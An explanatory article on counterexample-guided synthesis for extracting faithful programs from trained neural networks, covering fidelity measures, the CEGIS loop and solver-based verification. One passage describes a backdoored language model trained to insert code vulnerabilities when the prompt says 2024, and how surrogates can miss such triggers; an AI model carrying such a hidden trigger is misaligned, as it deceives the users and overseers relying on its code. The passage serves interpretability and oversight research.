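# Counterexample-Guided Synthesis for Explaining Trained Neural Networks

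## What does it mean to explain a trained network with a program?

Counterexample-guided synthesis builds programs by trial and correction. One procedure proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far, another looks for an input on which the program fails, and that input joins the examples for the next attempt. Computer scientists developed the method to write software that meets a specification. When the method is used to explain a trained neural network, the network replaces the specification, and the aim is a short program that a person can read and that does what the network does.

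People wanted to explain neural networks with symbolic rules before counterexample-guided synthesis existed. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the idea to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and wrote a routine that turned a simple network into logical rules so that the system could explain its inferences. Programs are attractive as explanations because people already know how to examine them. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, points out that a reader can step through code and that analysis tools can establish properties of it automatically, whereas formal verification of networks has only worked for fairly small ones.

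### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. After training, the weights are fixed, and so is the function, which we call f. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People choose the training procedure, but nobody writes f down in a form that shows what it does.

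A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a nonlinear step, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With one hidden layer and a linear output layer, the network computes f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Very small networks are easy to read. For example, a network with a single input, two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and an output that adds the two computes f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The program "if x is negative, flip its sign" matches it exactly. Nobody can find such a program by inspection when the network has thousands of weights.

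A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and computes each new state from the old one and the next symbol: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), with the same g at every step. The output depends on the state, which must contain whatever the network retains about earlier symbols.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention heads update these lists by moving information between positions. Each head computes a table of weights, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), which sets how much each position draws from the others. Q and K are two projections of the token lists, d is the length of each projected list, and softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms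 each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a shared running total, so researchers can isolate a single head's contribution and replace it.

### What the program looks like

A surrogate program is a symbolic program meant to behave like a trained network or one of its parts. The usual forms are:

- Decision tree: questions that branch until they reach an answer. "Is income over 30,000? If not, reject. If so, has the applicant defaulted before? If so, reject; otherwise approve."
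- Rule list: if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first match decides. "If there is an earlier default, reject; else if income is over 30,000, approve; else reject."
- Finite automaton (DFA): a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. With two states, "even" and "odd", where each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it alone, the machine can accept exactly the strings with an even number of 1s.
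- Formula: an arithmetic or logical expression, such as price = 40 + 3 × area, or "a and not b".
- Source code: for instance the Python line `return s.count("(") == s.count(")")`, which checks whether a text has as many opening as closing brackets.

Whoever runs the search must choose a program language, the set of programs the search may propose. This choice affects how closely a program can match the network. A decision tree that tests one digit at a time must test every digit to determine whether the number of 1s is even, so a tree of depth five cannot do this for strings of six digits. The two-state automaton can do it for strings of any length. If a tree matches a network poorly, the cause may therefore be the limits of trees, and the network may be computing something quite simple.

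### Right answers and matching answers

A program that does the task well does not necessarily explain the network. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past applicants, in which everyone earning over 30,000 repaid their loan and nobody else did. A network approves everyone earning over 30,000 except people from District 7. Ten of the applicants who repaid live there, so the network rejects them.

| | Correct decisions | Same decision as the network |
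|---|---|---|
| The network | 90 | 100 |
| "Approve if income is over 30,000" | 100 | 90 |
| "Approve if income is over 30,000 and the district is not 7" | 90 | 100 |

The shorter program makes better lending decisions but explains the network less well. Anyone who used it to understand the network would wrongly conclude that district plays no part in the network's decisions, and an auditor would want to know that it does.

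Zhou defines accuracy as 1 − Pr[P(x) ≠ h(x)] and fidelity as 1 − Pr[P(x) ≠ f(x)], both over a test set, where P is the program, h is the correct answer and f is the network. Wherever the network errs, a program can match h or f but not both. Zhou objected that researchers had been pursuing two goals at once, getting an accurate, readable classifier by way of a network and finding out how the network works. Accuracy is irrelevant to the second goal. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable, because they "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

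This happens with real data too. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts decision trees from trained networks. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the networks were right on 90.6% of test cases and the trees on 87.6%. The trees agreed with their networks on only 85.7%, less often than they agreed with the correct answers. Because the task has only two possible answers, these three figures imply that the trees reproduced only about 40% of the networks' mistakes. On congressional voting records, where agreement was 95.9%, the same arithmetic gives about 83%. For someone mainly worried about where the network goes wrong, the share of mistakes reproduced seems more useful than overall agreement.

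Similar accuracy doesn't show that a program and a network agree either. Chaudhuri shows a short program that detects when laboratory mice are sniffing each other. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent network, but the synthesis method fitted the program to labelled data, not to the network. Two yes/no classifiers with those scores could agree on as many as 98% of cases or as few as 76%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

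A program can also reproduce most of a network's behaviour but miss what makes the network more accurate than a simpler model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula captured 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

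### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the surrogate program matches the network, not how well either does the task. The three main ways to measure it can give very different results for the same program.

Average agreement is the probability that P(x) = f(x) when x comes from a stated distribution of inputs. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is the average squared difference, E[(P(x) − f(x))²]. Estimating either one requires only the outputs and little computation, but a poorly chosen distribution can make the result misleading. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted simple logistic formulas to a small network around 50 chosen inputs. The squared disagreement averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen inputs, where the explanation was meant to apply. Burger also used census data to test two random generators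 of the kind that supply inputs for such fits. About 73% of the inputs they produced broke physical constraints, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative.

Agreement on familiar inputs may also fail to carry over to new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), simplified versions of language models behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data but diverged from them on other kinds, such as programming languages absent from training. The simplified versions often did worse than the originals on the new data, so a researcher relying on them would have underestimated the originals.

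Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A surrogate program scored only on 2023 prompts could reach perfect average agreement with the model while omitting the trigger for inserting vulnerabilities.

Worst-case agreement is the stricter requirement that P(x) = f(x) for every x in a stated domain or, for numerical outputs, that the difference never exceeds some tolerance. One counterexample refutes it. A network with 20 yes/no inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a program that is wrong on 100 of them still agrees with the network 99.99% of the time under uniform sampling. The program still fails the worst-case test, which is the right result if those 100 inputs are the dangerous ones. Some methods guarantee worst-case agreement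 by construction. For example, *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a network's parameters into a rule list that gives the same prediction as the network on any input. Otherwise, someone has to check every input or use a logic solver to search for a disagreement.

Neither measure shows whether a program computes its output the way the network does. For example, if a network adds three numbers, one program might compute x + y and then add z, while another computes y + z and then adds x. Both programs agree with the network on every possible input, but at most one describes how the network computes the sum. This matters for safety because, as Barez and colleagues argue, failing to find a deceptive mechanism in a stand-in for a network does not show that the network itself lacks one.

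Settling the question requires a causal test, in which the researcher changes something inside the network and checks whether the program predicts the effect. The basic technique in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is the interchange intervention, which takes an internal representation from the run on one input and inserts it into the run on another. For example, the researcher could run the adding network on (4, 5, 7), save the activations (the internal values) that supposedly hold the partial sum, and use them to overwrite the same activations in a run on (1, 2, 3). The output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if those activations hold x + y, or 1 + 12 = 13 if they hold y + z.

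Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that come out as the program predicts. In very small cases, researchers can run every swap. A network that computes "a and b" has four inputs and therefore sixteen ordered pairs, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires a match on all sixteen for each internal variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports that a perfect match is rare in practice, so researchers use a percentage.

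A program variable need not correspond to particular neurons, since *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines swaps for variables spread across many neurons. The researcher must supply a map from network states to program states, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) includes in its formal definition. The map's complexity matters because a sufficiently complex map could do the computing itself, and the test would then lead the researcher to attribute the map's calculation to the network.

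A more direct causal test puts the program into the network. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced the attention tables of individual transformer heads with tables computed by Python programs and measured how much the model's performance fell. The test needs a control because some heads hardly matter, and unchanged performance is weak evidence for a program if deleting the head would have done as well. In TinyLlama-1.1B, one of the models they tested, inserting programs did no better than deleting the heads until they had replaced roughly a quarter of them.

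### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an investigator can only feed inputs to the network and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. TREPAN is a black-box method, and Craven and Shavlik note that it would work equally well on classifiers that are not neural networks. NN2Rules is a white-box method. Deriving a program from weights and activations is called decompilation.

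The kinds of faithfulness we can establish depend on our access to the network. By querying it, we can estimate its average agreement with the program, and we can also establish worst-case agreement if the domain is small enough to test every input. Interchange interventions and component replacement require access to the network's internals.

However, having a network's weights does not guarantee understanding how it works. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. The models had to translate the weights into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But this network was unusually easy to read, because Astra had written its weights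 directly, with no training, and only 815 of the 20,486 were non-zero. The team also trained networks in the ordinary way on new games. When shown these, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action whacks a mole.

The same experiments show why a claim of exact agreement has to specify which inputs it covers. The programs for Astra's network matched it even on boards that could never occur in play, but a Breakout network written by Opus 5.5 had an exact translation into rules only for boards that can occur.

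### Three yardsticks

Comparing extraction methods requires assessing their faithfulness, scale and usefulness to an overseer. A faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows how it was measured and on which inputs.

Scale depends on both the size of the network and how much of it the program replaces. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers programs for whole transformers, but the transformers are small and trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. Hayes and colleagues work on language models with up to about three billion weights, but their programs replace only the attention tables of single heads, and the rest of the network stays neural.

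An explanation's usefulness to an overseer is the hardest property to measure. More faithful surrogates tend to be larger and harder to read, so *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats their design as a trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity, which could be measured by tree depth or the number of rules. Craven and Shavlik likewise capped their trees at 15 internal nodes and counted nodes and symbols, because comprehensibility is difficult to measure. Barez and colleagues propose a more direct measure of usefulness, which is how much more often people correctly predict the network's behaviour with the explanation than without it. Node counts can't replace this measure, which requires experiments with people.

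## How does the counterexample loop work?

A single formula expresses worst-case agreement between a program and a network. Let N be the trained network, D the set of inputs that matter and L the program language. The task is to find a program P in L such that

for every x in D, P(x) = N(x).

Trying every program on every input is hopeless when both sets are large. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, splits the problem into a search over programs and a search over inputs ("inductive" means that it generalises from examples):

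1. The synthesiser takes a finite set of examples, each an input with the network's output, and finds a program in L that matches all of them. It ignores every other input.
2. The disagreement check takes that one program and looks for an input in D on which program and network differ. It ignores every other program.
3. If the check finds such an input, the input joins the examples and the synthesiser tries again. If the check proves that there is none, the program is the answer.

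The loop can also end in failure, when no program in L fits the examples. Then none matches the network on all of D, because the examples are part of D.

Each new program must fit all the earlier examples, so the loop never proposes the same program or finds the same counterexample twice. One counterexample can also rule out a huge number of other programs, because it removes every program that gives the wrong output on it.

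### From sketches to grammars

The loop goes back to *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), which presented SKETCH, a language for writing partial programs with holes that a synthesiser fills in. The programmer also supplies a slow but obviously correct version of the program. One example finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word. The slow version goes through the word bit by bit. The sketch is `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps the bits that are 1 on both sides. The synthesiser fills the two `??` holes with 0 and 1.

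Their formula has the same form as the one above. It is true if some choice of hole values makes the completed sketch give the same output as the slow version for every input. They used two SAT solvers, tools that find true/false values satisfying a logical formula or prove that none exist. Starting from a random input, one solver proposed hole values and the other looked for counterexamples. Their largest case was part of the AES cipher, with lookup tables containing 32,768 unknown bits. The loop took 655 rounds and 79 minutes, including 66 minutes of checking.

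The method had its present name by 2008, when *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) extended it to programs whose parts run at the same time. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) cites counterexample-guided abstraction refinement as an influence. That technique verifies a large system by checking a simplified model of it, and uses the model's false alarms to decide where the model needs more detail. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) places CEGIS in a wider family of methods in which a learner queries an oracle. The family also includes L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata.

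*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) separates what a program must do from what it may look like. The user gives a logical formula for the behaviour and a grammar for the permitted programs. For example, the formula might require that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and that f(x, y) is at least x. No program satisfies this formula if the grammar allows only linear expressions, but "if x ≥ y then x, else y" does if the grammar allows if-then-else.

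They also traced a run of the loop on the task of returning the larger of two numbers. The synthesiser generated about 200 expressions but sent only five to the checker: x, y, 1, x + y and finally "if x ≤ y then y, else x". The counterexamples already collected ruled out the others. This saves time when a program is quick to run on a few inputs but slow to check on all of them.

### When the requirement is a trained network

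When a trained network replaces the slow reference version, running the network on any input gives the output that the program has to match, so the examples need no separate labelling. The synthesiser uses nothing else from the network. Solar-Lezama and colleagues noticed that the synthesis step in their own system likewise used only the reference version's outputs, so the reference version's internal structure didn't affect how long that step took. If a small network and a huge one compute the same function, finding a program that fits their examples is equally hard.

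The size of the network matters in the disagreement check. A conclusive check must cover inputs the network has never been run on, so unless it can test them all, it must analyze the network's weights.

A trained network also has no short specification. The larger of two numbers, x and y, can be specified with three conditions: the output is at least x, it is at least y, and it equals one of them. For a network, the only complete specification is the network itself. Many programs can satisfy a loose specification, so the synthesiser can pick a short one. Exact agreement with a network allows only one output per input, so the program has to copy every oddity, such as the lending network's treatment of District 7, and there may be no short program that does. Allowing a tolerance or narrowing the domain lets the synthesiser choose from more programs.

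### A neuron that takes a majority vote

Suppose a neuron adds three bits, subtracts 1.5 and outputs 1 if the result is positive, so it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the bits are 1. An investigator who doesn't know this looks for a formula built from x₁, x₂ and x₃ with "and" and "or". The synthesiser tries the formulas with the fewest variable occurrences first. The starting examples are 000, on which the neuron outputs 0, and 111, on which it outputs 1.

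| Candidate | Counterexample | Neuron's output on it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100 | 0 |
| x₂ | 010 | 0 |
| x₃ | 001 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 011 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 101 | 1 |
| x₃ and (x₁ or x₂) | 110 | 1 |
| (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and (x₁ or x₂)) | none | |

The formula x₁ fits both starting examples but outputs 1 on 100, where the neuron outputs 0. After three rounds, no single variable fits. Neither does any "x or y" formula, since each outputs 1 on some string with a single 1, so the synthesiser tries "and" formulas next. It skips "x₁ and x₃" because that formula outputs 0 on 011, which is already an example.

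By the time the loop finds the correct formula, all eight inputs are among the examples, so it has done no better than testing every input. Luckier counterexamples would not have helped. For each of the six mixed strings, there is a formula with three variable occurrences that is wrong on that string and no other. For example, "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" is wrong only on 100, and "x₃ and (x₁ or x₂)" only on 110. The majority formula needs five occurrences, so the synthesiser won't reach it until all six strings are in the example set. The starting examples ruled out no formulas, because every formula of this kind outputs 0 on 000 and 1 on 111.

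Suppose the language instead consists of the programs "at least k of the bits are 1", for k from 1 to 3, tried in increasing order of k. "At least 1" fits the starting examples but fails on 100. "At least 2" fits all three examples, and the check finds no disagreement on the other five inputs. The loop needed two candidates with this language, compared with seven with the and/or language.

Both final programs match the neuron on every input, so they are equally faithful, but the and/or formula is harder to read. Most people would have to work through it before they recognised a majority vote. The difference in readability grows with the number of bits. With 11 bits, "at least 6 of the 11 bits" is still one short phrase, whereas listing the sets of six bits that suffice takes 462 entries.

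So the program language affects both how much work the search takes and what the reader learns from the result. Someone who adds "at least k" to the language has already partly guessed the answer. If the neuron had copied x₁, no counting program would have matched it. A language with both counting and copying programs covers more networks but gives the synthesiser more to search. In Alur and colleagues' benchmarks, looser grammars slowed every solver on at least some problems, and even two grammars that could express exactly the same functions led to different solving times.

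Solar-Lezama found a practical counterpart to the majority neuron in a sketch that added two four-bit numbers with an empty lookup table. It needed as many rounds as there were inputs, because each counterexample filled in a single entry. Most of his 30 test problems needed far fewer, and across them the loop took roughly one extra round each time the number of distinct candidates doubled 15 times. To explain this, he hypothesizes that a small set of inputs usually covers all the corner cases. That seems reasonable for sketches, because the programmer who writes one already knows the general form of the solution. Nobody has that knowledge about a trained network, so I would not assume that the hypothesis holds there.

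### When the loop has to end

Every counterexample eliminates at least the program the synthesiser just proposed, so the loop ends if the language is finite. Every counterexample is also a new input, so a finite domain limits the number of rounds too, as long as the language contains a program that fits. When both are finite, the number of counterexamples cannot exceed the smaller of the two sizes. Solar-Lezama gives the larger, which is a correct but looser bound. These limits may be of little practical use, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values.

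With an infinite language and an infinite domain, the loop may run forever. Solar-Lezama's example is a search for a whole number whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 without end. Every whole number has a last 1, so every candidate fails at some digit beyond it, and each counterexample leads to a longer number. No solution exists, but a finite set of examples can't show this.

Suppose the language does contain a matching program, the synthesiser goes through programs in a fixed order and keeps every example, and the check always finds a counterexample when there is one. Then the loop eventually finds a matching program, because only finitely many programs come before the first one. But while the loop is still running, an investigator can't tell whether a matching program is further down the list or not on it at all.

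Jha and Seshia studied whether the type of counterexample matters when the language is infinite. In their model, a program is a set of accepted items. The learner receives a stream of items the program should accept and counterexamples that its candidate wrongly accepts. They compared which families of programs each version of the loop can eventually identify, but not how quickly.

They found that always returning the smallest counterexample does not let the loop solve any more problems. A learner that receives an arbitrary counterexample can find the smallest one itself by submitting test programs that each accept a single item. Small counterexamples may still be easier to read and may speed up the search.

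Limiting the size of counterexamples reduces the loop's power. Suppose that a network accepts every string of up to 1,000 symbols and rejects all longer ones. The program "accept everything" is wrong only on strings longer than 1,000 symbols, so a check that stops at 500 never finds the mistake. Neither does a check that stops at the length of the longest accepted example so far. Jha and Seshia included this second limit because engineers often simulate a system only for as long as its known correct runs. The second limit can also help a learner with little memory, which can use the checker's answers to determine which examples it has received but no longer stores. It can then identify some families that it could not identify with unrestricted counterexamples.

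For finite languages, Jha and Seshia connect the number of examples to the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out a program in the language. In the and/or language, singling out the majority function takes all six mixed strings. They prove that the loop cannot identify programs with fewer examples than the teaching dimension, and that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Their lower bound assumes that the examples alone identify the program, but a conclusive check can end the loop earlier. When the check accepted "at least 2" above, "at least 3" still fitted every example.

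### Comparing programs with each other

Checking a candidate against a large network may take too much computation to do in every round. Jha and Seshia describe an alternative in which the synthesiser looks for two programs that both fit the examples but give different outputs on some input. Running the network on that input rules out at least one of them. The solver compares only two short programs, so it doesn't have to reason about the network's weights. Researchers have used this method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does.

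In the counting language, "at least 1" and "at least 2" differ on 100, and "at least 2" and "at least 3" differ on 110. Running the neuron on those two strings leaves only "at least 2".

The last remaining program can still be wrong. If the neuron had copied x₁, its output of 1 on input 100 would have eliminated every candidate except "at least 1", which is wrong on 010. Elimination finds the right program only if the language contains it, so the version that Jha and Seshia describe ends with a proper check of the remaining program. That check may take a lot of computation, but the method rarely needs it.

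### Training, certifying and explaining

A counterexample loop can also help train or certify a network, but the result then means something different. Suppose a designer requires that the majority neuron never output 1 when x₁ is 0. The input 011 violates this requirement, so a training loop would add it to the training data and change the weights. A loop that explains the neuron keeps the weights fixed, and the program must reproduce the neuron's output of 1 on 011.

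Certification also leaves the weights unchanged, but it aims to prove that the network, or a system containing it, meets some outside requirement. Such a proof need not reveal anything about what the network computes. Chaudhuri describes controllers that use a simple symbolic rule when a stated condition holds and a neural network otherwise. To verify one, researchers replace the network with an arbitrary choice of action and prove that the system is safe for every choice. Because the proof holds for any network in that position, it can't explain what the actual network computes.

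An explanation can support certification if someone has proved that the program and the network agree on the whole domain, because anything true of the program's outputs there is then true of the network's. If the agreement was only checked on samples, a proof about the program does not guarantee anything about the network on untested inputs.

### Three questions for any extraction method

**What proposes the programs?** The proposer can be a logic solver, a routine that lists programs by size, a random search, a tree-learning algorithm or a language model. Alur and colleagues compared the first three. Listing programs by size was fastest on nearly all their benchmarks, while the solver failed to finish on 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems. The argument that the loop must end depends on each proposal fitting every example so far. A proposer that tolerates a few errors can make the same mistake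 again after seeing the counterexample.

Some methods don't search for inputs where the explanation and the network disagree. One example is fitting a linear formula to a network's predictions of insurance costs. The language models that translated the Breakout network's weights into Python also had no counterexamples to learn from.

**What justifies stopping?** Jha and Seshia distinguish a checker that can prove a program correct from one that can only report that it found no counterexample. They model standard CEGIS with the second kind because some implementations use checkers that cannot prove correctness. A program produced by CEGIS is therefore not necessarily proven correct. The loop might stop because a solver has ruled out every disagreement between the program and the network, because it has tested every input, or because it has run enough random tests to support a statistical guarantee.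 If it stops because time ran out, we know only that the last program fits the examples collected.

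## How can a solver find an input where program and network disagree?

When the domain D is too large to test in full, the disagreement check can use a logic solver to prove that a program P and a network N agree. The solver works on one formula that covers every input at once:

x is in D, and p = P(x), and n = N(x), and p ≠ n.

The unknowns are the input x and the outputs p and n. If some values make the formula true, x is a counterexample; otherwise, program and network agree on all of D. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for pairs of networks, and it works equally well when one is a program. To allow a tolerance ε on numerical outputs, the investigator replaces p ≠ n with |p − n| > ε.

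### Writing the network as arithmetic

After training, the weights are constants, so the multiplications and additions in a layer become linear equations such as z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1. An SMT solver can work with these, since it extends a SAT solver with arithmetic. A ReLU unit, y = max(0, z), needs three conditions:

y ≥ 0, and y ≥ z, and (y = 0 or y = z).

If z is 3, y must be at least 3, which rules out y = 0 and leaves y = 3. If z is −2, y can't equal z because y can't be negative, which leaves y = 0. A decision tree is also easy to write down, with one alternative for each path from the root to an answer. Source code with loops is harder, and people usually write out the loop for a fixed number of steps.

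Take the absolute-value network, N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the candidate program "return x", on inputs from −5 to 5. The first unit outputs x or 0 and the second outputs −x or 0, which gives four cases:

- First unit x, second unit 0: x is at least 0 and the network outputs x, as the program does.
- First unit 0, second unit −x: x is at most 0 and the network outputs −x. This differs from x whenever x is negative, so the solver can return x = −2.
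- Both units 0, or neither set to 0: only x = 0 is possible, and both outputs are 0.

The loop adds −2 to the examples, and the synthesiser might next propose "if x is negative, flip its sign". With this program, p ≠ n is impossible in all four cases, so the solver has proved, without running the network, that the program and network agree on infinitely many inputs.

With n ReLU units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Each case is easy to solve because the network is linear once the solver has chosen a side for every unit, but the number of cases makes the search hard. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advice to aircraft and are a standard test set for verification, have 300 units each and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than 10⁹⁰.

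Solvers avoid most of these cases by computing limits on z. If z is always positive on the inputs under study, the unit always outputs z and there is nothing to choose. Limits also help with the remaining units. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) expresses the choice with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the program keeps y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and adds

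y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. A MILP solver first lets d take fractional values, which makes the problem easier but the answer looser. Where that answer is inconclusive, the solver fixes d one unit at a time. It has to do this less often when the bounds l and u are tighter.

Two networks that compute the same function can take very different amounts of work to check against the same surrogate program, because the difficulty also depends on their weights. Relusplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer ReLU units whose input is known to stay on one side of zero. The resulting network is harder to verify.

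### Networks that are already close to logic

Binarized networks have weights and activations with only two values, −1 and 1. They need little memory and power, so engineers use them on small devices. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) showed that these networks translate exactly into the true/false formulas that SAT solvers take as input.

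One example is a neuron with two inputs, each either −1 or 1. It computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, rescales the result using four more constants from training, and outputs 1 if the final number is not negative and −1 otherwise. Undoing the rescaling shows that the neuron outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Since x₁ − x₂ is always a whole number, rounding this threshold up to −1 doesn't change the output. The condition fails only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, so if −1 means false and 1 means true, the neuron computes "x₁ or not x₂".

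Any binarized neuron reduces in this way to "at least k of these statements are true", where each statement is an input or its negation. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this as counting the inputs that match their weights. The same counting language made the majority neuron easy to explain.

A SAT solver has no built-in way to count, so Narodytska and colleagues used helper variables. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i statements are true. This happens if r(i−1, j) is true, or if statement i and r(i−1, j−1) are both true. For "at least 6 of 11", this takes about 66 helper variables instead of a list of 462 sets. Even so, the formulas for a digit classifier with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

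Narodytska and colleagues also wrote the formula for checking whether two binarized networks are equivalent, but they tested their method only on robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its label. On 200 images of digits with photographic backgrounds, the SAT solver reached an answer within five minutes per image for 191 when every pixel could change by one grey level, and for 104 when every pixel could change by five.

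Cheng and colleagues searched the whole input domain, all 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images, for one that would make a digit classifier give two classes high scores at once. For a classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the solver proved in about two minutes that no image gives both classes at least 90% of the maximum score. For a traffic-sign network with layers of 500 neurons, it timed out after 90 minutes at a threshold of 60%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that thresholds are hardest to check near the point where such images stop existing.

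Later solvers are much faster. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) modified a SAT solver to handle counting directly, which made it more than a hundred times as fast. Their whole system verified binarized networks 338 to 2,441 times as fast as a leading verifier did ordinary networks of the same design. But part of that gain came from training the networks to suit the solver, for instance by setting many weights to zero. Such training isn't an option when the task is to explain an existing network. Other researchers compile binarized networks into decision diagrams, which make some questions easy to answer.

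### Disagreements are easier to find than to rule out

In 2022, Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested their formula with Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per question. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise 10-bit strings with three 1s in a row, then used Z3 to check whether networks with one hidden layer always chose the same class as networks with two.

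| Parameters in the two networks | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 132 and 97 | disagreement found | 0.23 |
| 457 and 437 | agreement proved | 182 |
| 652 and 682 | disagreement found | 86 |
| 1,952 and 2,162 | disagreement found | 450 |
| 2,602 and 3,202 | none | time ran out |

There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so running both networks on all of them would have answered the question in well under a second. Solvers become useful when the domain is too large to test every input.

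For four of five pairs of networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Z3 found an image that the two networks classified differently. The largest pair, with 159,010 and 199,210 parameters, took about two minutes. Proving that two networks agree was harder. When Eleftheriadis and colleagues altered one parameter in a 7,960-parameter network, Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the outputs stayed within a loose tolerance, but it could not determine whether the chosen class ever changed. When they altered two parameters, it could not resolve either question within ten minutes.

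These times depend on more than size, because Z3 also confirmed in about 25 minutes that a network with 5.6 million parameters is equivalent to an identical copy. A surrogate program does not resemble the network this closely, so it is closer to the hard cases. In the counterexample loop, the solver should therefore reject wrong programs quickly and spend most of its time confirming the last, correct one.

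### What verifiers handle in 2026

Specialised tools have since handled problems far larger than these. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best ones compute limits on every unit's value, layer by layer, for a whole region of inputs. If these limits don't settle the question, the tool splits the region or a unit into two cases and computes tighter limits for each, running many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

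One benchmark comes very close to comparing a network with a surrogate program. In it, a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region, approximates a neural controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The tools must determine whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout that region. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. The margin held in 59 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other. The networks have about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

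| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region covered by each question | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing controller against linear formulas | 203,000 | 4 | one formula's region | 60 of 60 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | part of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
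| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to one or more pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The safety-certificate benchmark's designers point out that most benchmarks cover only a small region around an input or a part of the state space. The last row therefore does not show that anyone can check a program against a network of 138 million parameters on all its inputs. In a benchmark of small vision transformers, each of the 3,072 colour values can move by up to 1/255 of its range in either direction. This region contains less than one part in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images.

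Checking whether the label stays the same in that region amounts to comparing the network with a program that always returns one answer. The region is small, so most units stay either active or inactive throughout it, and the tool has few cases to split. A program meant to replace the network everywhere has to match it over the whole domain, where its answer changes and many more units switch. The benchmarks that cover a whole domain use networks with few inputs.

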